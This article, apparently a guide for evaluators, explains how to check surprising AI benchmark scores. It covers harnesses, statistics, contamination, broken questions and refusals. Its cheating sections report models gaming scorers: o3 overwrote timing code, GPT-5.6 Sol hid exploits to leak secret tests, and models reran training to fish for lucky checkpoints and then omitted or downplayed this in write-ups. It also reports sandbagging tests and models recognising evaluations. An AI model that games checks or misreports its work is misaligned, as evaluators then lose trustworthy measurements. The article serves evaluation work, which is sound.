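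METR has the same difficulty at a higher level. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and its 95% interval for the time horizon of an early version of Mythos ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. If horizons double every four months, that range spans nearly 11 months of progress.

Adding longer tasks narrows the interval. When METR enlarged its suite in January, the upper bound for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR (2026) soon described the new suite as "now nearly saturated".

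A test's ceiling can hide a surprise as well as exaggerate one. Two models that both solve nearly every problem will look equally able even if one is far stronger, and a reader may wrongly conclude that progress has stalled. A score near the ceiling should therefore be recorded as "at least" some value, and a forecaster should count a forecast as right or wrong only if that lower bound settles it.

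### The same model in a different harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize, which built it, scores models on how efficiently they play compared with people. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference came mostly from memory. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and to condense long histories. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness, far above its best score in the first. (The two headline scores also used different effort settings.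 At maximum effort in both harnesses, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%.)

Many people then compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW had published the mixed comparison itself. The proper comparison is with Astra's score on the Standard harness, which was 62.7%. That 55-point rise is still surprising, but the mixed comparison overstated it by 37 points.

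Sol's 7.8% had also surprised OpenAI, but by being so low. OpenAI reran Sol on the benchmark's public games with similar memory features switched on. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI obviously prefers the higher number, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra make it easy to believe that the missing memory features had lowered Sol's score.

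The right harness depends on the purpose. Someone checking whether Astra beat a forecast must use the harness the forecast named. ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair one for comparing developers. A government worried about what people could do with Astra should look at the higher score, because anyone can build a system with those features.

Changing the harness also affects scores outside puzzle games. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI reports that it moves scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model. Both are several times the margin expected from chance on 500 tasks. The number of tasks also varies. OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 when it tested two of its models, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses 484. Epoch also upgraded its harness significantly in February 2026.

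An open model's score also depends on the company hosting it. Epoch ran GLM-4.6 through some 15 hosting services on GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 difficult science questions. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives scores, read from Epoch's chart, of about 80% at the best services and below 40% at the worst. The services supposedly all used the same weights, but some refused requests when they were busy, and others returned empty answers or cut them off early. To expose these problems, Epoch retried each failed question up to three times and then marked it wrong, which it does not do in its normal evaluations. So the halved scores mainly reflect bad service. Epoch also found that services handle new models worse than established ones, so the risk of a misleading score is greatest in the days after a release, when most people are looking at the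 results.

GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so it can be hard to tell whether a difference in scores comes from chance or from the setup. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and sampling settings for another open model, the score moved between 74% and 80%, a spread that chance alone could produce on a test of this size.

### When the measuring scale changes

METR's two revisions in early 2026 changed Opus 4.5's horizon only a little, but they changed some other models' horizons much more. In January, METR added 73 tasks to its suite, removed 15, revised 53 and moved to new testing software. The software made little difference on the new suite, but the task changes had a large effect, as these estimates show.

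| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

GPT-5's time horizon was 16 times GPT-4's on METR's old task suite and 59 times on the new one. Combining GPT-4's value from an old chart with GPT-5's from a new one would give 25 times, which is wrong for both suites. Switching to the new suite also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new suite is better, but says the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend.

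The March correction, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, fixed a mistake in the curve fitting. METR's software had penalized steep curves, which made every model's fitted curve a little too shallow. A shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, and for strong models, which have few failures on long tasks to pull the curve down, this made the horizon too long. Weak models' horizons tended to be too short.

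The correction did not remove the underlying sensitivity. As an experiment, METR counted all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. The model's horizon *fell* from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper without those failures. Other reasonable curves lower recent horizons by up to 35%. All of these changes are within METR's published intervals, which is a good reason to compare intervals and ignore the third digit.

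### A procedure before calling a result surprising

1. Rerun the test. Decide the number of runs beforehand and keep them all, since rerunning until the score looks normal is as misleading as reporting the best of several tries. More runs remove only the luck in the model's answers, and the luck in the choice of tasks remains. In an example that Miller works through, a second answer to each question cuts the variance by a third, and no number of further answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Reruns won't expose cheating either, because a model can cheat every time.

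2. Fix the harness. Use the model version, harness, token budget, hosting service, task set and scoring rule that the forecast named. Where that is no longer possible, run the previous model in the new setup and restate the forecast from its new score. This also gives a paired comparison.

3. Restate the interval. Allow for related tasks, for the number of tests and models examined, and for any ceiling. Then combine the uncertainty in the score with the uncertainty in the forecast. If the two are independent and have margins *a* and *b*, the margin on the gap between them is √(a² + b²). A forecast range that already includes measurement error should not have it added again.

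4. Call the result surprising only if the gap is larger than that margin.

Suppose a forecaster expects a true score of 40%, give or take 10 points, and the model gets 55% on 66 independent tasks. The score is outside the forecast range of 30 to 50%, but it is not yet surprising, because a score on 66 tasks has its own margin of 12 points. The two margins combine to 15.6 points, which is more than the 15-point gap between the forecast and the score. If the evaluator increases the number of tasks to 264 and the score is still 55%, the combined margin falls to 11.7 points, and the result is surprising.

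## Checking a score that is higher than expected

A high score can be an artefact even if reruns in the right harness reproduce it. The model may have cheated, or it may have been trained on the answers. The scoring program may have accepted bad work. Somebody may have reported the best of several runs, or tested a version of the model that nobody else can use. The score alone rarely shows which of these happened, but each fault leaves evidence elsewhere, mostly in the transcripts.

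### Cheating

In spring 2025, METR tested OpenAI's model o3 on a task that rewarded speed. o3 overwrote Python's timing functions with code that returned very short times, so it got a high score for a program that computed little or nothing. On another task, it found the correct values in the memory of the running test and returned them as its own answer. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest* says METR found behaviour like this in roughly 1 to 2% of test cases.

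Models that cheat often seem to know that users would not want them to. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models from several developers showed this understanding and disavowed cheating when asked. A model's assurance that it does not cheat is therefore very weak evidence.

An evaluator can decide whether a solution was cheating without settling what the model understood. NIST, the US standards agency, counts a solution as cheating if it goes against the evaluator's intent, even if no rule forbade it.

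One sign of cheating is a result too good for the work behind it, such as a program that finishes before it could have done the calculation. Another is a command that opens or edits the scoring files. The clearest sign is success at an impossible task. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks, which a model can pass only by cheating. According to NIST, some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. The models most likely to score surprisingly high may therefore also be the most likely to have cheated.

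### How much cheating to expect

In late 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched its old transcripts for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who describe the audit, report that models succeeded by cheating in 0.3% of logs on Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises. On SWE-bench Verified, models cheated successfully by finding the answer in 0.1% of logs and by gaming the scoring in 0.2%. In 4.8% of logs on an internal cybersecurity benchmark, models succeeded by crashing a server instead of exploiting the flaw they were supposed to find.

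These are lower bounds, because a search finds only some of the cases. They convert into points on the score. The cheating CAISI found on SWE-bench Verified added at most 0.3 points to the average, far less than the 3.6-point margin due to chance. The cheating it found on the internal benchmark added nearly five points. One model can do most of the cheating even when the average effect is small, so an evaluator with one surprising score still has to check that model's transcripts.

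The latest independent rates come from Gray Swan, an AI safety company that launched a public tracker in late 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives these rates across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
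| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst. (Gray Swan has developed safety tests jointly with Nvidia, but it evidently didn't go easy on its partner.)

These percentages are useful for deciding how much checking a benchmark score needs. They shouldn't be subtracted from the score, because they depend on how easy and tempting it is to cheat in a given scenario. A startling result from Gemini 3.8 Flash deserves a thorough review before anyone quotes it. Models with low rates need review too. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it warned that seeing far fewer bad tendencies in future models might make it more worried, because those models might have learned to evade detection.

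### Contamination

In October 2026 Epoch AI published the first results of InnovationEval, a test in which a model has to invent a new way of training language models. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, compare the model's invention with SDPO, a technique from a recent paper that the model is not supposed to have seen. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, but it had trained on newer data that probably included the paper. Its transcript showed it searching the starting code for "SDPO", and its method was a partial reimplementation of SDPO, which its write-up never mentioned. Owen and Bye attribute the score mostly to memorization, though even with that help Astra did not match the original paper.

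Other models look up the answer during the test. Scale AI, a company that also evaluates models, found some of them searching the web for benchmark questions. When it blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. On SWE-bench Verified, agents read the project's version history, which contained later versions of the code they were supposed to fix.

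If the evaluator suspects that the model looked up answers, they can block the source and rerun the test, as Scale AI did. Memorization is harder to remove. OpenAI recommends testing whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it, and using private or newly written tasks where possible. A drop in score from public to private tasks is a warning sign of memorization but not proof, because a few influential tasks can cause the drop. METR suspects this happened with Opus 4.6.

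### Scorer errors

A scoring program can also give credit for bad work when the model hasn't cheated. For instance, it may compare only the first line of an answer, or treat a crash as a pass. The transcript then looks like an honest but wrong attempt, so a search for suspicious behaviour will miss the scoring error.

The easiest check is to submit a blank answer and a deliberately wrong one and see whether either passes. It also helps to look at which other models succeeded, since a hard task that weak models also pass is suspect. Very short successes are suspect too. In a review of 6,390 transcripts from nine models on 71 cybersecurity tasks, UK AISI looked for successful runs in which the model had sent fewer than two messages, which would have meant a correct guess or broken scoring, and found none. But a faulty scorer can accept long wrong answers too, so someone also has to mark a sample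 of the successes by hand.

### The best of several runs

A model that usually fails a task can still be likely to solve it at least once in ten attempts. It is a mistake to report the ten-attempt success rate as if it were the rate for one attempt, or to compare it with another model's single-attempt rate. UK AISI labels its figures properly, reporting that the newest models in its review solved 55% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts.

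The winner's curse also applies to repeated runs of one model. If the scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points too high on average.

InnovationEval shows that a model can select favorable results itself. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each. Neither made much progress, so both reran nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to score well by luck. In its transcript, Fable 5 described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the metrics, and Sol's left them out.

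Owen and Bye excluded these gains, which left Fable 5 with no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the gain from SDPO, but it slowed training a lot. After adjusting for time and counting only the legitimate part, they put it at 15%. They are unsure whether the models were cheating on purpose or were confused. In both cases, the remedy is to count all the runs, including the discarded ones, and then repeat the chosen run from scratch, because a lucky score will usually drop when the run is repeated.

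### A version nobody released

In April 2025, Meta launched its open model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised that it ranked second on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation rather than the one people could download. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

The score was accurate, since the votes for the experimental version were real, but it belonged to a different model from the one released. The word "experimental" in the model's name indicated this. Anyone reading a surprising score should check whether the exact version on the leaderboard is the released one, and test the released version if it isn't.

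The right version depends on the question. A buyer cares about the released model, but a government that wants to know what a company can already build should also care about the unreleased one, especially if it is stronger.

### How a transcript review works

Reviewers should first write down what will count as cheating. METR's rule covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task disallows. Without a written rule, people can argue each case to get the score they want.

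They then choose which transcripts to read, because they usually can't read all of them closely. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a team that spent over a hundred hours on the logs from two case studies, in which agents had six days to do research. METR has about a thousand runs per model, though most are much shorter.

Reviewers can estimate how common cheating is from a random sample of transcripts, but the sample has to be large if cheating is rare. If they read *n* transcripts and find nothing, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/*n*, so after 100 clean transcripts the rate could still be about 3%. They would have to read about 1,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding even one case at the 0.3% rate that CAISI found on Cybench, but only 61 at a rate of 4.8%.

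When checking a time horizon, reviewers should read every success on the longest tasks and a random sample of the rest, because a few successes on long tasks can determine the result.

Software can help search large numbers of transcripts. A keyword search can find signs of known tricks, such as the name of a scoring file, and a language model can look for less predictable ones. The searching model needs to read the commands in a transcript as well as the commentary, because a model can cheat in a command and say nothing about it. UK AISI's scanner, which was mainly looking for refusals, read the commentary one message at a time and did not read the commands. Such a scanner would miss most of the evidence of cheating.

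People then have to check whether the flagged runs contain cheating. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 runs contain cheating, and that the search flags 90% of those and 5% of the honest runs. It will flag 18 real cases and 49 false ones. If the evaluator failed every flagged run without reading it, nearly three quarters of those failures would be mistakes. The search would also miss two real cases, so reviewers should read some of the unflagged runs too. Ideally, they would not know how much each decision changes the score, and would check a score they liked just as carefully.

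Finally, they recalculate the result. An invented example, using the curve from the first section with a steepness of 1, shows how much the result depends on how they treat cheating. In the example, a model makes 20 attempts at 12-hour tasks, of which eight are honest successes, eight are cheats and four are failures.

| Treatment of the eight cheats | Success rate | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 8 of 20 | 8 hours |
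| Discarded | 8 of 12 | 24 hours |
| Successes | 16 of 20 | 48 hours |

If the evaluator closes the loopholes and repeats those eight attempts, some will presumably succeed and others fail, which would put the horizon between 8 and 48 hours. This is the best way to resolve the uncertainty, but it takes time and new test code. If the evaluator doesn't do it, the honest choice is to report the whole range.

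### GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol

The review produced a single usable score for GPT-5.4, about 6 hours instead of about 13. The difference is slightly more than one doubling, or four to five months of progress at the recent pace. At 13 hours, GPT-5.4 would have been slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 and would have more than doubled the 5.8 hours of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. At 6 hours, it was about level with GPT-5.3-Codex and far behind Opus 4.6.

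GPT-5.6 Sol was much harder to measure. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same type of harness. On one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer. OpenAI had given METR the final version of the model, so METR was unlikely to have tested the wrong version.

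| Treatment of Sol's cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The first and last figures differ by a factor of 24, which is about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

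Each row depends on an assumption that METR could not check. Counting cheats as failures assumes Sol could not have done those tasks honestly, though it may have cheated because that was easier. Counting them as successes assumes it could have done all of those tasks honestly. Discarding them assumes that Sol cheated on a representative sample of tasks. If it cheated mostly where it was stuck, the remaining runs overstate its ability. Discarding also left METR with no data on several of the informative long tasks, which is why the interval in that row is so wide.

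METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The comparison is fair under METR's standard rule, but it is weak evidence that Sol is no better than Opus 4.6, because Sol lost more successes under that rule than a model that cheats less would.

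### Falling back on the trend

METR still had to assess the risk. It concluded that Sol was probably not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research, and so would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it.

Relying on the trend is reasonable up to a point, because a nearly uninformative measurement should barely change prior expectations. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February, a doubling every four months gives about 24 hours in June. A horizon of 270 hours would be three and a half doublings above that, or 14 months ahead of the trend. METR would need good evidence to believe in such a jump, which a score full of detected cheating doesn't provide.

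Reviewers had also found the cheating in the transcripts, which gave METR a reason to distrust the 270-hour figure that did not depend on the trend. If METR had rejected the score because it was off the trend, then citing the trend to show that Sol was unexceptional would have been circular. Someone who reasons that way can never discover that a trend has broken. It would also be circular to choose 11.3 hours because it looks about right, plot it, and later use the chart as evidence about the next model.

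Even when used properly, the trend provides no evidence about Sol in particular, because it would have supported the same conclusion about any model released that month, including one that really was 14 months ahead. Only the scores from OpenAI could show whether Sol was that far ahead, and METR's summary doesn't identify those scores. Their strength as evidence depends on some details that outsiders can't see.

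Cheating raises scores, so if Sol also cheated on OpenAI's benchmarks and still showed no great leap, its real ability is probably no higher than those scores suggest, which supports METR's position. This doesn't hold if the benchmarks were close to their ceiling, where even a large leap would not show, or if OpenAI tested Sol in a weak harness. OpenAI also chose which scores to share, and it had reason to prefer an unremarkable result because its critical threshold for AI self-improvement was at stake.

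METR's conclusion was reasonable in June, but it relied heavily on prior expectations and on OpenAI's word. It would have been better supported by a test that Sol could have passed if the conclusion were wrong, with scoring checked by someone outside OpenAI. InnovationEval came close to this four months later. After Epoch itself removed the inflated part of the result, Sol had achieved 15% of one paper's gain, which is poor for a model that might automate AI research. This is only one task, but the result supports METR's conclusion independently of the time-horizon trend and OpenAI's figures.

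### Whether a clever cheat shows ability

Counting a cheat as a failure can seem wrong when the cheat took skill, as Sol's hidden exploits did. A weaker model might not have managed them. If stronger models do cheat more, as NIST reports, a clever cheat is some evidence that the model is capable.

A model that breaks into the scoring system has shown that it can find and exploit a weakness in software. If the evaluator wanted to know whether the model could attack computer systems, the break-in is nearly direct evidence that it can, and marking the task as failed would omit the most important finding. If the task was to design a better training method, the break-in provides very little evidence about whether the model could have done it.

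Many cheats are simple. CAISI's examples include copying a solution from the internet and disabling the checks in a test so that the test passes. A model that does this may well have been able to do the task, but the run provides no evidence that it could.

Skill at the task and skill at gaming it can also occur in the same model. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a forum post, reports an experiment in which models tried to shorten the training time of a small image classifier. Fable's best run took 1.828 seconds, compared with the previous record of 1.978, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on the record at all. The title gives Fable first place in gaming the task as well. An evaluator who dismissed everything Fable did because it sometimes cheats would miss a real capability. (The record was also the best of five runs, so it shows what Fable can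 find in five tries and not what it does typically.)

It helps to ask whether the trick would work outside the test. Crashing a server is useful to an attacker who wants it offline, even if the task asked for something subtler, but disabling checks doesn't help an employer who needs working software. Such habits can also make a model worse at real work. According to Transformer, OpenAI's system card for Sol estimates that the model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 1 in 400 coding tasks drawn from OpenAI employees' work.

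An evaluator can therefore mark the original task as failed and record the exploit as a separate result, with a description and a severity rating. For example, the evaluator can report Sol's break-in as a cybersecurity finding without counting it as 20 hours of legitimate programming.

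## Checking a score that is lower than expected

Some low scores are correct, but others come from a question with no right answer, a scoring program that rejects good work, a refusal, a poor harness, a budget that ran out, or a model that underperformed on purpose. Most of these problems also leave evidence in the transcripts, but reviewers have to read the failed attempts to find it.

### Broken questions and wrong answer keys

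In mid-2026, published scores suggested that the best models were mediocre at physics. GPT-5.6 Sol got 47% on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a large set of expert-written questions, and 32% on CritPt, a set of problems modelled on small research projects. Physicists who used such models in their work thought much more highly of them. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, a Yale-led project, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists find out why the models had lost points.

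They audited six benchmarks. They ran Sol on 502 questions from four of them, and the original scoring rejected 250 of its answers. Physics PhD students then sorted the rejected answers by why they were rejected.

| Cause | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the question or the answer key | 143 | 57% |
| Fault in the scoring program | 95 | 38% |
| Physics error by the model | 12 | 5% |

One answer key gave −√2, although its own algebra led to 2 − √2. Another question asked for an electron's time of flight without giving a distance or a speed. The scoring program also gave Sol no credit for answering P/(3√6) where the key had √6P/18, although the two are equal.

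Two of the students reviewed 196 of the answers and gave different verdicts on 56, which a third reviewer settled. In 34 of those cases, both blamed the test and disagreed only about which part of it had failed. In the other 22, they disagreed about whether Sol was wrong. Even if Sol was wrong in all 22, it would have made at most 34 real errors in 250, so the main finding would still hold. A bigger worry is that reviewers saw an AI-generated preliminary review of each case, which could have biased them all in the same direction.

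### The answers marked right

Nobody reviewed the 252 answers that the original scoring had accepted. Some of those questions may be broken too, and Sol may have matched a wrong answer key. The 12 errors include only mistakes among the rejected answers, so Sol's total number of errors could be higher.

This also affects the corrected scores. Ansari and colleagues removed the questions that reviewers had found faulty and reran Sol with a better grader. Multiplying each average score by the number of questions gives the number Sol got right in a typical attempt.

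| Benchmark | Questions kept | Average score | Correct answers per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 87 of 100 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 26.5 → 78.5 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 of 100 | 13.0% → 94.6% | 13 → 70 |
| UGPhysics | 82 of 100 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 83 → 75.5 |
| HLE physics | 116 of 202 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 95.5 → 91.2 |

On the first two benchmarks, Sol got credit for far more answers, mostly because the new grader recognised equivalent formulas. On the other two, it got slightly fewer answers right than before, and its scores rose only because the tests had become shorter.

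Removing broken questions is legitimate, but the reviewers looked only at questions Sol had failed, and removing 86 sound questions from that group would have raised the HLE score about as much. The rise is therefore no evidence that the questions were broken. That evidence comes from the reviewers' verdicts, so their disagreements matter. Ansari and colleagues reply that Sol often solved a question correctly when the answer key was wrong, so the excluded questions weren't simply the ones it couldn't do.

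### CritPt, from 32% to 94%

The most quotable result of the audit is that Sol went from 32.3% to 94.4% on CritPt. These two figures measure different things.

The first score is Sol's average over five attempts, and the second is the share of problems it solved at least once in four attempts. A model that solved every problem half the time would score 50% by the first method and 94% by the second. Sol's average on the corrected problems was 87.5%, which is the figure to compare with 32.3%.

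The problems also differ. CritPt has 70, but the team found suitable experts for only 56. They repaired 19 of these and dropped two they could not repair, which left 54. If Sol had failed all 16 missing problems, its average over the full set would be 67.5%, still more than double the original score. So the choice of problems can't explain the whole gap.

The setups also differed. Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*, the source of the 32.3%, explains that the company runs models without an agent harness and sends their answers to a grading server that the benchmark's creators maintain. Ansari and colleagues let Sol use tools in OpenAI's Codex. They had no access to the official answers, so their reviewers worked out new ones, with one reviewer per problem. Reviewers could use AI tools as long as they verified the results themselves, which leaves some risk that the new answer key and Sol's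 answers contain the same mistake.

Sol averaged 82.6% on the 56 problems before anyone repaired the questions. Ansari and colleagues conclude that most of the gap came from the evaluation rather than from flaws in the questions, and they suspect grading errors like those on PHYBench. That is plausible, but the tools may also have helped a lot, and nobody has separated the two effects. To separate them, someone could run Sol with tools and grade it on the official server, then run it without tools and grade it with the new key.

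Other evidence also suggests that the original score was far too low. Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the problem statements, and its model Claude Fable 5.1 then averaged 88.4%. The highest score on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for the original version is only 35.7%, from the newer Fable 5.2. If every new model stalls near the same low score, the test may well have a fault that ability can't overcome. CritPt now has a second version, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists its 40 hardest problems as part of the company's main index.

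More than 50 physicists at over 30 institutions created CritPt, according to Epoch AI, yet the Yale team found faults in 21 of the 56 problems they checked.

Sol also made real mistakes. In all four attempts at one HLE question, it correctly found three factors, 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the factors. Ansari and colleagues also set GPT-based agents to work on several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents have not fully solved any of them. The corrected scores show that Sol is very good at well-posed problems with a definite answer, but not that it is good at physics research.

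### Coding and mathematics

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) suggests that faulty tasks, rather than a levelling off in coding ability, may explain the small gain. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of those tasks.

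The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required a particular implementation. In one case, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a code change that had fixed three.

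The 59.4% is a share of the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because models often failed them. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set of 500. A model that could not guess the hidden requirements would therefore score no more than about 84%, however capable it was.

But some models did not have to guess. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks, worth six percentage points, that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them showed that it remembered the project's release notes. So some scores on the benchmark were too low and others were too high. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

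OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro. It then audited that benchmark too, and now estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

Epoch AI had a similar experience with FrontierMath, its own collection of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch said it believed most of the flags were valid, but waited for a full human review before publishing new scores. In June, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) puts the corrected and removed problems at 42% of the original set. Because Epoch reviewed the whole benchmark, it avoided the bias of auditing only a model's failures.

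### Why the best models hit the most broken questions

Broken questions make up a much larger share of a strong model's failures than of a weak model's. Suppose that 10 of a test's 100 questions are broken and every model fails them. A weak model that solves 40% of the 90 sound questions fails the other 54, so broken questions make up about a sixth of its 64 failures. A strong model that solves 90% of the sound questions fails only nine of them, so broken questions make up more than half of its 19 failures.

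An evaluator can look for them in several ways:

- Ask an expert to attempt the question before seeing the answer key. The reviewers in the CritPt audit had to outline their own approach first.
- Run the official solution through the scoring program, and then the same solution in a different but equivalent form. Both should pass.
- Look for questions where several unrelated models give the same "wrong" answer. They may share a misconception, but the key may also be wrong.
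- Review a random sample of the accepted answers by the same rules as the rejected ones.

### Refusals

UK AISI reviewed 6,390 cybersecurity transcripts and noticed that about 30% of one model's transcripts were unusually long, at around 800 messages. Almost all of the model's messages in these transcripts were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model usually submitted these refusals as answers, calling the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The scoring program recorded these attempts as ordinary failures.

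Refusals can make a score understate what a model can do. If a model refuses 30 of 100 attempts and succeeds in 21, its score is 21%, but its success rate on the attempts it didn't refuse is 21 out of 70, or 30%. If it could have succeeded in every attempt it refused, its true rate would be 51%. The 30% figure is not necessarily the best estimate, because models may refuse the most dangerous tasks most often, and those may be unusually hard or easy. The best remedy is to get a version of the model without the safeguards and run the test again.

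Keyword searches catch outright refusals fairly well, but models that stop trying after a while are harder to spot. One such model wrote a long farewell that began "My dearest friend, after much deep reflection" and said it had no access to the program it was supposed to analyse. UK AISI found that long messages like this tended to appear when a model had stopped using its tools, so a drop in tool use is a good warning sign. Reviewers should also check whether the model's excuse is true, because if the program really was missing, the task was broken.

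Some settings also failed silently. UK AISI set every reasoning model to "high" effort, but two of them used hardly any reasoning tokens. This was visible in the token counts but not in the success rates.

A refusal is a real failure for someone buying the product, but a government worried about theft of the model should assume that the thief will remove the refusals.

### Weak elicitation

Almost any failure might disappear with a better prompt or better tools, so an evaluator needs a rule for when to stop improving the prompt and tools. METR has proposed a rule that sorts failures by how easily somebody could fix them.

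| Kind of failure | Example | During development | In the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The harness cuts off the end of the instructions, or the model refuses | Fix it | Fix it and rerun or continue the task, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Make an honest effort to improve it | Leave it as a failure |
| Trade-off | The model checks its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Look for a fix that doesn't harm other tasks | Treat it as spurious, or leave it if the fix didn't carry over |

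A model's habit counts as spurious if it consistently errs in the same direction and an attentive person without special expertise could notice and correct it. For example, a model that always underestimates the difficulty of the task has a spurious problem, but if it misjudges difficulty in both directions, the problem is probably real.

Development ends when no spurious failures remain and the evaluator has fixed every other major type of failure, or the five most important types if fixing those only reveals new ones. Low success on even the easy tasks suggests that the elicitation is still poor, as does worse tool use than in earlier models.

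This procedure can overstate ability, most obviously when the evaluator counts a refusal as a success without knowing whether the model could have finished the task. The bias is partly intentional, because METR wanted to measure what people could get a model to do with moderate further work, including people who had stolen it and could retrain it. The procedure would be wrong for a fair comparison between two products. METR also described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not confirmed by experiment that failures fall into these three groups.

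### Too small a budget

The UK's AI Security Institute found that giving models ten times as many tokens improved their performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%. If that is a relative gain, a model that completed 10 steps of an attack on the smaller budget would complete at most about 16 on the larger one.

An evaluator can test whether too small a token budget lowered the score by running the model at several budgets and plotting the scores. If the curve has flattened, more tokens probably won't help, at least in that harness. If it is still rising at the largest budget, OpenAI recommends that evaluators say so when they publish the score. An evaluator who can't afford a full set of runs can look at how the failed runs ended. A model that was making progress when it hit the limit might have succeeded with more tokens, while one that had been repeating the same mistake for hours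 probably wouldn't have.

The cost per success can be more informative than the success rate. Suppose an attack costs $200 in tokens per attempt and works 5% of the time. An attacker would pay $4,000 per success on average, which many criminals could afford, even though a 5% success rate would look like near-total failure in a test summary.

### Sandbagging

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, checked GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. It put the model in a situation where high scores might lead the developer to block the model's release or make it unlearn what it knew, and checked whether the model performed worse.

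According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 did not underperform when it had a reason to, scoring 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third task. But in 52% of the samples with that incentive, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it recognised a test of its alignment (roughly, whether it would behave as its developers intend). Apollo found such signs in 0% of the comparison samples without the incentive.

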